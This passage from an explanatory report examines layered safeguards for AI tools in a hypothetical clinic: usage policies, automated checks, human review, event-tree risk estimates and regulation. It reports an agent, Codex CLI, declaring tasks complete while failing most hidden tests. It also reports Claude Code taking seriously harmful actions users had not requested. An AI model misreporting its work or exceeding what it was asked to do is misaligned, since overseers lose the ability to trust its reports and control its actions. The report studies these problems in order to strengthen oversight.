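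The file clearly affected one agent's ordinary work. One of its rules was to require an idempotency key, a label that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, wherever a request might be retried. Another was to do exactly what the task asked. The two rules conflicted on these projects, which Dhuri had not intended. Three agents mostly followed the task, and their scores on his hidden tests hardly changed. Codex CLI added the key, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete despite passing fewer than half of the hidden tests.

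The rules file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, so adding the key was a reasonable interpretation, and the drop doesn't mean that Codex CLI failed to follow its instructions. Conflicting instructions could cause the same problem at the clinic, so its developers should put a check behind every instruction that protects patients from serious injury.

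### Protection or blame

Critics see usage policies as a way for companies to avoid responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes one critic who believed OpenAI's earlier wording was meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. Baker Donelson, a law firm, also describes that wording as essentially an attempt to limit liability. OpenAI's statement that it had not changed how the model behaves supports this view. People could still get medical advice from the model, but the terms now put more of the responsibility on them.

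The case for policies is that the other layers can't make some uses safe. Suppose a patient writes to the clinic about a new lump. The developers can't test every possible illness, and the output check has nothing in the record to compare with the draft reply. A clinician who starts from a fluent, reassuring draft may not think of questions she would have asked if she had written the reply herself. If the clinic bans drafts for messages about new symptoms, nobody has to catch a wrongly reassuring one. Similarly, a provider usually can't tell from a request whether a licensed doctor will see the answer, so it can only require its customers to involve one.

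The critics are right about rules that only tell people to be careful. If a clinic demands careful review but gives its clinician 40 messages and no time to review them, the rule mostly determines who gets blamed for mistakes. The critics are less convincing about rules that remove a dangerous use or require something of a person who can do it. OpenAI's new wording is an improvement by that standard, because a business that builds a medical tool can hire a doctor to review its advice, while a patient at home usually can't.

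A company may be unable to shift the blame anyway. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares, and it replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

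Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The airline had to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

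The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that answered customers without human review. It also left open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part.

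## Having people review what the tool produces

No employee at Air Canada read the chatbot's reply before Jake Moffatt did. At the clinic, every draft goes to a clinician first, and she can correct errors that got past the other layers. This protects patients only if she notices the errors, so they are no safer if she approves everything.

### What a reviewer needs

Government Communications listed expertise, time and authority as the things a reviewer must have. She also needs evidence to check the output against, and she has to meet errors often enough to keep looking for them. For the clinic, the five conditions might look like this:

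| Condition | When the clinic meets it | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The clinician knows the usual dose of the medicine | She can't tell that two tablets are too many |
| Time | She has two minutes for each draft | She reads the first line and approves |
| Evidence | The patient's message and prescription appear beside the draft | She relies on her memory |
| Authority | She can reject a draft without giving a manager a reason | She sends a draft she has doubts about |
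| Frequent errors | She finds something to correct most days | After weeks of good drafts, she stops expecting a bad one |

The last condition becomes harder to meet as developers improve the model. If one draft in 1,000 is dangerous and the clinic handles 200 a day, a dangerous draft arrives about once every five days. Each improvement makes that gap longer and the reviewer less likely to be alert when a dangerous draft arrives.

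Human review is weak in two main ways. Automation bias makes people accept an output because a machine produced it, and it is strongest when they lack the knowledge or evidence to judge for themselves. Approval fatigue makes people check less carefully as requests pile up, and it comes from having too little time and seeing too few errors. The same reviewer can easily have both problems.

### Automation bias

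According to the research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people with automation bias follow a machine's wrong advice and miss problems it didn't flag. For example, a clinician might approve a mistakenly doubled dose, or fail to notice that a draft about a prescription ignores the patient's chest pain.

Knowledge gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated this share of the mammograms correctly:

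| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, yet the readers did not become sceptical enough. Frequent errors probably make reviewers more sceptical only when they find out that they have missed something. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working AI system, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe is from AI, not how often a hospital's radiologists make mistakes.

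Effort also affects how well people review. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Participants who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify. A clinician who must open three screens to confirm a dose will therefore confirm fewer doses than one who can see the prescription beside the draft.

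A randomised trial in Pakistan tested doctors who had already learned about the weaknesses of language models. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw suggestions without errors, while the other saw suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious mistakes. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received the mistakes scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial ran from June to August 2025, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

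The course did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice. But every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. The comparison group also received correct advice instead of none, so some of the gap may exist because that advice helped them, not because the other doctors trusted the mistakes.

### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code's permission prompts appear to give reviewers much of what they need, since each prompt displays the command and the programmer can refuse it immediately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well people use these prompts. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous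 command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

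That decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands. Had they stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about five in six. Many probably weren't reading the prompts closely even at the start. The decline may also look steeper than it was for any one person. Testers who rush through the prompts reach the fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may be overrepresented in the late results. Placing the dangerous command at a random position would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic does not report doing so.

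With so many testers, chance could plausibly shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less certain that they behaved as programmers do at work. The code wasn't theirs, and a deleted database wouldn't have hurt them, so they had less reason to be careful. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was more obvious than many real dangers. Anthropic also published the results in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome of the comparison. The study is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but it doesn't show how often real users do so.

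### What Claude Code's users do

In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action. They reject 39% of its plans, which list the steps of a task before work begins. A low refusal rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also refuse 3% of requests if the other 97% were fine. And a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way.

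The difference still suggests that people give plans more thought than permission prompts. A plan usually arrives when the user is already thinking about the task, while a permission prompt interrupts her in the middle of it, perhaps after many others that day. Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An employer that relies on these prompts as a safeguard may have less protection than it thinks.

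Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A language model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check, Claude Code had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

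This doesn't show that the check caused the difference. Users chose their own settings, and some may have kept manual approval because they were working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. The data came only from users who had agreed to share it, and they may differ from other users.

Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe settings appear different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each setting has 100,000 sessions, six of which involve serious harm. If the safety software flags 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then serious harm appears in 6% of the flagged manual sessions but only 2.4% of the flagged automated ones. To find out whether the check reduces harm, Anthropic would have to assign users to a setting at random and count the harm across all their sessions.

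### Doctors reviewing drafts

Doctors did much better than the testers in one study of AI-drafted notes, though the study included only one invented statement. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that drafts the notes patients take away from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases without AI. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing the model's drafts.

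One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the least experienced left them in. The detection rate was therefore 83%, but with only six reviewers the 95% interval is 44% to 97%. All six reviewed the same error, so the result is also weak evidence about other kinds. The physicians had written up each patient themselves shortly before, which probably made a false procedure easier to spot than it would be on a normal shift.

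The drafts reduced the median writing time from 69.5 to 32 seconds. Three other physicians then rated all the notes without knowing how they had been written. They rated the unedited drafts slightly more complete and correct than the edited versions, which were more concise. The differences in completeness and correctness were not significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case, and the raters often disagreed about correctness. Still, editing did not noticeably improve a typical draft. The benefit of review came from catching rare serious errors, and an inattentive reviewer does the most harm by missing one.

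### Tracing the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

People often cite a much larger number in support of human review. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that American doctors dictated in 2016. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care.

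The percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, and the notes went through two rounds of review:

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 (63.6%) |
| After editing by a professional transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) |

The total fell by 121 notes, 106 of them through editing by the transcriptionists, whose job was to edit such text. The doctors' review then roughly halved what remained. Doctors might have removed more errors if they had received the raw text, since the transcriptionists had probably left them the harder ones. Even so, a clinic that drops the transcriptionist and keeps only the doctor can't expect a fall to 7.8%.

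Speech recognition errors in 2016 were also easier to spot than a language model's. The software might write "cereal high resolution anoscopy" instead of "serial high resolution anoscopy", which is obviously wrong. A language model's mistakes usually appear in fluent, sensible sentences, so a doctor has to check the text against the facts to find them.

### Drafts of replies to patients

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and found that most measured the quality of the drafts or the time they took. In a study based on 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That is far higher than the rate of one in 1,000 imagined for the clinic, which makes the reviewer's work more important.

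Clinicians don't accept such drafts automatically. In the pilots that measured use, they started from the AI's draft for no more than about 20% of messages on average. But they may have rejected drafts for tone or irrelevance rather than errors, and usage rates don't measure how many errors remained in the drafts they used.

Reviewing may take more time than managers expect. One of the studies, of 10,679 replies, found that physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Every study that compared lengths found that the AI's replies were longer. Researchers who analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). If the clinic shortens its clinicians' shifts because the assistant is supposed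 to save time, it may take away the time they need to review the drafts.

### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements, because there is no text to check. If a draft reply gives a patient's dose as two tablets, the clinician can look at the prescription and see that the dose is one. If the draft leaves out the warning to take the tablet with food, she has to know that a complete reply would include it and notice that it is missing. A draft can also be entirely accurate but fail to address the one sentence in the patient's message that mentioned chest pain.

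Omissions are common too. O'Kane and colleagues report a study in which AI software invented 1.47% of the sentences in its clinical notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. The researchers classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major, meaning that they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That gives about 6.5 major inventions per 1,000 note sentences and 5.8 major omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. A transcript normally has many more sentences than the note that summarises it, so a consultation probably produces more major omissions than major inventions.

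In one case in Zhou and colleagues' data, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, a strong and addictive opioid, every four hours "as needed" for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The signed note read normally but described a regular dose.

The discharge study shows how easily researchers can miss this problem. Song and colleagues found omissions in six of the 50 drafts. In 21 of 36 cases, the physicians had left out the same items when writing without AI. The researchers concluded that the missing items were probably unimportant. That may be right, but reviewers would also find it hard to restore items they tend to leave out themselves. The published audit doesn't report how often the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts.

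### Programmers reviewing code

Security flaws are often omissions, and code that lacks a safeguard may otherwise work perfectly. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), an early and widely known experiment, suggested that AI assistants made this problem worse. The researchers gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. The 33 who had an assistant wrote insecure solutions more often on four of the five tasks than the 14 who did not, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure.

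That result comes from an early assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and 85% of the participants were students. Other experiments from the period had less clear results. One with 58 students found that an assistant increased critical security flaws by at most 10%. Another, with 25 students and professionals, found that an assistant improved security only on complex problems.

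In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional programmers. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without AI. The tasks were to set up an encrypted connection and to let a program read a user's Gmail account with the user's permission. Copilot helped the programmers write code that worked, but it did not significantly improve or worsen the code's security overall.

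The programmers remained overconfident, and many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure. All of them knew that the researchers would judge the security of their code, yet only two mentioned security in their requests to Copilot. The study didn't require security training, so some of them lacked the knowledge to review code for security, with or without AI. When the researchers later asked Copilot for secure code, it avoided some of the flaws but not all. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, so newer models may well write safer code, but the programmers would be no better at recognising the flaws that remain.

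### Judging before seeing the output

Asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer is among the remedies for weak review with the most direct support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced overreliance. It works against automation bias because the reviewer has her own view to compare with the output.

At the clinic, the software could first show the clinician the patient's message and prescription, and have her enter how many tablets the patient should take today before it displays the draft. If she had entered one tablet, a draft recommending two would immediately look wrong. Listing the points the reply must cover before seeing the draft could also help her notice omissions.

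The main drawback is time, since someone who works out the whole answer first saves little by having a draft. The clinic could require the extra step only for messages about doses or symptoms. If it took 30 seconds per message, 20 such messages a day would add ten minutes. The method also suits questions with a definite answer better than long documents, where a reviewer can't form an opinion on every sentence in advance.

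### Evidence and explanations

Reviewers also do better with evidence they can check quickly, but an AI's explanation of its own answer is a poor substitute for such evidence. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task unaided.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares several kinds of supporting information for people judging AI-generated answers, including a PDF and a language model's explanation. Participants given the explanation, which also recommended whether to accept the answer, relied too much on the AI and missed errors. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the other kinds of information, but they seemed to put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. So the clinic would do better to put the relevant line of the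 prescription beside the dose than to add a sentence explaining why the draft is correct.

### A second reviewer

Zhou and colleagues' study provides some evidence for having a second reviewer. Transcriptionists removed errors from the notes, and doctors then removed some that the transcriptionists had missed. But the study compared successive versions of the same notes, so it did not test two reviewers against one. The study also had two trained people independently mark the errors in 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found.

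Two reviewers with different skills are likely to help more than two with the same training. A pharmacist might spot a dangerous combination of medicines that a nurse would miss, while the nurse might notice that the patient sounds frightened. The second reviewer should judge the draft without seeing the first reviewer's decision, because a colleague's approval could easily have the same effect as a machine's. Reviewing every draft twice would double the work, so the clinic might reserve the second review for replies that change how a patient takes a medicine.

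### Fewer decisions and smaller workloads

The case for asking people to make fewer and larger decisions rests mostly on the difference between Claude Code's 3% and 39% refusal rates. Nobody assigned similar tasks to the two kinds of request, so the difference is only suggestive. Larger decisions also have a disadvantage, because a programmer who approves a sensible plan has not approved every command Claude Code will use to carry it out, and the plan may omit a dangerous one. Individual commands would still need an automated check.

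*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes 75 health workers in New York who used an AI that drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. They used 19.4% of the drafts. If the AI had drafted replies only when someone intended to respond, it would have spared them much unnecessary reading, and they could have answered just as many messages.

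The clinic can also limit how many drafts each clinician has to review. Reviewing 200 drafts at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes. If the rota allows only three hours, clinicians have 54 seconds per draft. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's study is a reason for shorter sessions, but the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so breaks alone would have left most of them undetected.

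### Planted test errors

Because real errors are rare, the clinic's software could occasionally insert a draft with a known mistake, record what the clinician does with it, and tell her immediately afterwards that it was a test. If it planted four a day, clinicians would see about 20 dangerous drafts in the five days it takes for a real one to arrive. They would have more reason to keep looking and would learn which mistakes they tend to overlook. These benefits are plausible, but the tester study does not measure them because each tester saw only one planted command.

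Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how well clinicians catch errors. Over 20 working days, the clinic would plant 80 errors. If clinicians approved 20 of them, their miss rate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 35%. The clinic could then test whether a shorter queue or a new screen layout lowered the miss rate, which it can't learn from approval records.

The software must stop an approved test draft before it reaches a patient. It should also never attach one to an urgent message, because the patient would have to wait while the clinician dealt with the test. Staff should know that the tests exist, and managers should use the results to correct the workload or the screen before they blame individuals. Otherwise clinicians may focus on recognising the tests. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones and include omissions, because a clinician who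 catches every doubled dose may still not notice when a warning has been left out.

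## Calculating the risk that remains when a layer is missing

By planting errors, the clinic learns how often its clinicians miss them. To estimate how many wrong replies reach patients, it also needs error rates for the other layers and a way to combine them. Engineers do this with an event tree, which starts with an event that could lead to harm and splits at each safeguard into two branches, one where the safeguard works and one where it fails.

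### An event tree for the clinic

Suppose the clinic belongs to a group of practices that share the assistant. Without a usage policy, their staff would request 10,000 drafts a month. The other figures are invented too:

- After developer validation, 2% of the drafts would be harmful, meaning that they could injure a patient if a clinician sent them unchanged. Without validation, the figure would be 5%.
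- The usage policy prevents 40% of the harmful drafts, because staff write the riskiest replies themselves.
- The output check misses 30% of the harmful drafts it examines.
- Clinicians miss 40% of the harmful drafts they read.

The group therefore starts with 200 harmful drafts a month:

| Layer | Harmful drafts arriving | Stopped | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | 200 | 80 | 120 |
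| Automated output check | 120 | 84 | 36 |
| User review | 36 | 21.6 | 14.4 |

The same calculation fits on one line:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 14.4

Patients receive an average of 14.4 harmful replies a month. Some of those patients will avoid harm by asking a pharmacist first, and the group could add a branch for that. The tree also leaves out mistakes in the replies that staff write themselves, so it makes the usage policy look slightly better than it is.

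Multiplying the rates assumes that the layers fail independently, which here means that clinicians miss 40% of harmful drafts whether or not the check would have caught them. If the drafts that get past the check are also the hardest for clinicians to spot, more than 14.4 harmful replies will reach patients.

### Removing one layer at a time

To see what a layer contributes, the group can remove it and repeat the calculation. Without validation, the 2% becomes 5%. Removing any other layer changes its factor to 1, because every harmful draft then gets past that stage.

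| Missing layer | Harmful replies a month | Compared with all layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 1 |
| Developer validation | 36 | 2.5 times |
| Usage policy | 24 | 1.7 times |
| Automated output check | 48 | 3.3 times |
| User review | 36 | 2.5 times |

Losing the check would do the most harm, so the group should pay for an alarm that sounds when the check stops working. But the ratios measure the loss of a whole layer, and managers more often have to choose between improvements. Halving any one factor halves the total, so the best purchase is the improvement that cuts any factor by a large proportion for the least money.

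For example, 20 hours of a programmer's time might lower the check's miss rate from 30% to 20%, which would leave 9.6 harmful replies a month. An extra 20 hours of reading each month might lower the clinicians' miss rate from 40% to 35%, which would leave 12.6. The programmer's work is the better choice here because it leaves fewer harmful replies and takes the 20 hours only once.

A layer's value also depends on the other layers. If clinicians read 9,000 drafts a month at two minutes each, they spend 300 hours and prevent 21.6 harmful replies, or about one every 14 hours. If the check failed, the same 300 hours would prevent 72, or about one every four hours. With neither the check nor the review, patients would receive 120 harmful replies a month.

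### Separate trees for separate hazards

An average can hide a hazard that one layer never catches. Suppose ten of the 120 harmful drafts that reach the check contain a doubled dose, and the check still has no rule for this error. It passes all ten, and clinicians miss four of them. Doubled doses then make up 8% of the harmful drafts that reach the check but 28% of the harmful replies that patients receive.

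The check catches no doubled doses, so four a month would still get through if it were removed. Removing the clinicians' review instead would raise that to ten. If the programmers add a rule that catches nine of the ten, clinicians will miss an average of 0.4 a month, and the overall total will fall from 14.4 to 10.8.

The group should therefore draw a separate tree for each hazard that could kill or permanently injure someone. A single total also counts a fatal overdose and a stomach ache as one harmful reply each, the same fault that made the risk priority number misleading.

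### Which safeguards earn credit

The chemical industry uses a stricter calculation called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take one accident scenario at a time, such as a tank overflowing because a valve sticks. They estimate how often the valve sticks, multiply by the probability that each qualifying safeguard fails when needed, and compare the result with a target. In a hypothetical case, if the valve sticks once in ten years and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years. If the company's target is one overflow in 10,000 years, the tank needs another safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten.

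A safeguard has to meet four conditions before analysts count it:

- It is effective, so it can prevent the accident without help from another safeguard, and in time.
- It is independent of whatever started the accident and of every other safeguard that the analysts count.
- It is dependable, which usually means that it fails no more than one time in ten.
- It is auditable, so people can test it and inspect the records.

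Analysts don't normally count training, written procedures or warning signs as layers. These affect how often accidents start and how well the other safeguards work, so their effect belongs in the figures for both. The effect of developer validation also belongs in the starting figure, which for the group is the 2%.

Under these rules, an analyst would give the group no credit for its other layers, because the usage policy is a procedure, the check misses 30% of harmful drafts, and clinicians miss 40%. The analyst would plan for 200 harmful replies a month instead of the 14.4 expected with all three layers. That would be far too pessimistic if the invented rates were accurate. The rules are useful when the rates are guesses, because multiplying several optimistic guesses together can make a dangerous system look safe.

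User review often deserves little credit in the calculation, for reasons beyond its miss rate. A plant operator's response to an alarm can be credited with reducing risk, usually tenfold at most, if the alarm is clear, the correct response is written down and there is enough time. A clinician reading drafts gets no alarm and has to find the problem herself. She is also not fully independent of the other layers. She may relax because the check has passed the draft, and an out-of-date medicine list will mislead both her and the check. Professional testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands shown to them, which is a reason not to assume that a reviewer will be dependable.

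She could earn credit for a narrower task, such as finding the prescription entry that supports a dose. If the clinic tested her with 80 planted wrong doses, she could miss at most two to earn that credit. With two misses, the 95% interval for her miss rate has an upper end of about 9%, but a third miss would raise it to just above the 10% limit.

Software that compares every dose with the prescription could probably earn credit more easily, because it might be wrong less than one time in 100. The credit would apply only to wrong doses, and only when the prescription was correct.

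### An experiment without the handoff

Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, researchers at Duke University, tested an automated check on five language models that answered clinical questions (*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, preprint, August 2026). They then removed one layer, the handoff to clinicians, and repeated the test.

Each model had to attach a short form to its answer. The form stated what kind of advice the model was giving, how confident it was, what information was missing and which patient's record it had used. The check applied 15 fixed rules in five stages, which the researchers call gates:

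| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Schema | The form is complete and software can read it |
| Authority | The model stays within its role, for example by not giving a patient a diagnosis |
| Completeness | The model doesn't recommend treatment when it lacks necessary information |
| Tool | The record belongs to the right patient, and evidence supports any diagnosis or treatment |
| Metamorphic | The answer changes sensibly when the case changes, for example by not becoming more specific after information is removed |

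When an answer broke a rule, the check usually sent it back to the model for correction, up to twice, and then escalated the case. If the model had used the wrong patient's record, the check blocked the answer immediately.

With the handoff on, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every answer that the check blocked or escalated. With it off, the researchers scored the original answer as if the user had received it. These are the results on 200 invented cases, using the setting that gave each model its lowest violation rate without the handoff:

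| Model | Violations with no check | With the check but no handoff | With the check and handoff | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 34.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 13.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

A second set of 200 cases, drawn from hospital records, showed a similar pattern. Violations stayed at or below 6% for every model with the handoff, but ranged from 0% to about 50% without it, depending on the model.

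That range applies only to each model's best setting. When the check blocked answers without asking for corrections, Qwen's rate without the handoff reached 82%, higher than its 65% with no check. Blocking an answer can't make it worse, so the two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing.

Wu and colleagues attribute the ranking of the models to how often each one corrected its answer when asked. This explanation fits Qwen, which succeeded less than 10% of the time, and Sonnet, which succeeded in 82% to 96% of cases, but not Llama 8B. On the invented cases, Llama corrected 21 of 22 answers but still had a violation rate of 34.5% without the handoff. The check had blocked another 69 of its answers outright, so Llama was never asked to correct them. The share of answers withheld is a better guide to the violation rate without a handoff, because users would then receive those answers.

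The number of withheld answers also determines how much work a handoff creates. If the group's assistant made 10,000 drafts a month and the check withheld them at the same rate as for Qwen, clinicians would have to write 4,850 replies from scratch. At ten minutes each, that would take about 800 hours. At Sonnet's rate, they would write 50 replies, which would take about eight hours. Both models look safe in the column with the handoff, but a small clinic could handle the extra work only with Sonnet.

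The researchers ran a larger test with Llama 70B on 2,935 cases built from 645 patient encounters at three American hospital sites. The violation rate was 24.9% with no supervision, 2.4% with the check but no handoff, and 0.0% with both. The check withheld only 2% of the answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from the check and its requests for corrections, and the handoff removed the remaining violations.

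### What the 0.0% leaves out

No clinician took part in the handoff, so the 0.0% doesn't show that clinicians handle such cases safely. The researchers counted every withheld answer as safe once the fixed message had replaced it. They would have counted the case of the man with the tight chest as safe, even though nobody read his message until Monday. In an event tree, counting this way gives the person who receives the handoff a miss rate of zero.

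The violations were also breaches of the check's own rules, so an answer could follow every rule and still be medically wrong. One emergency physician reviewed 50 of the final outputs without knowing what the check had decided. The physician rated five of the 30 answers that the check had passed as potentially harmful, including two as potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. None of the outputs seemed harmful in the 20 cases where the check had withheld the answer, but all lacked critical information because the fixed message contained no medical advice.

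Five in 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 34%. If those 30 answers were typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,880 answers that the check passed would be potentially harmful, even though the violation rate was 0.0%. One physician's opinion of 30 answers is weak evidence for that estimate, and a second physician might have disagreed about some. It is still a good reason to have clinicians decide which drafts count as harmful before anyone calculates the check's miss rate.

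In another experiment, the researchers accidentally weakened a small Llama model by training it further on 1,920 examples meant to make it safer. The model then filled in the form less well, and without supervision its violation rate rose by 13 to 38 percentage points on three sets of cases. With the check and handoff on, the rate stayed below 1%. A group that watched only that final rate would not have noticed that its model had got worse, so it should also count the drafts that the check repairs or withholds.

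### The order of risk controls

No calculation can decide whether 14.4 harmful replies a month are acceptable. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, leaves that decision to the manufacturer, who must set criteria in advance. It does prescribe an order in which to look for ways to reduce a risk:

| Order | Kind of control | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
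| First | Safe design | Software copies the dose from the prescription, and the model can't write one |
| Second | Protective measures | The output check hands off any draft whose dose doesn't match |
| Third | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training | A notice on the screen reminds the clinician to check the dose |

The manufacturer uses a later kind of control only for risk that the earlier ones can't practicably remove. This order is reasonable because a safe design works on every draft, while a notice depends on someone reading it. A supplier reverses the order by relying on clinicians to find wrong doses when the software could have copied the right one.

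After adding the controls, the manufacturer assesses the residual risk of each hazard. If a risk is still too high and no further controls are practicable, the manufacturer must either show that the medical benefit outweighs it or change the product or its intended use. Finally, the manufacturer judges all the residual risks together, because together they can be too high even if each one is acceptable.

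### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires something similar for the systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be "judged to be acceptable". The article lists design, control measures, and information or training, much as ISO 14971 does. VDE, a German engineering association, says the article doesn't rank these measures but a European standard, EN 18228, does. VDE adds that a provider may not put a system on the market if the system's overall residual risk is unacceptable.

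The Act gives no number for an acceptable risk. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the Act alongside the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under this principle, the group would have to add the rule about doubled doses, which might take a programmer a day, even if 14.4 harmful replies were below its own limit.

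Articles 14 and 26 divide responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Article 14, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply a system that lets reviewers understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the user organisation to choose reviewers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 26 doesn't mention time, although a clinician with 40 messages left could fairly say she lacked support.

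All three articles will apply later than the EU originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

| Why the system is high-risk | Examples | Articles 9, 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III | Recruitment, education | 2 December 2027 |
| EU product safety law covers it, under Annex I | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |

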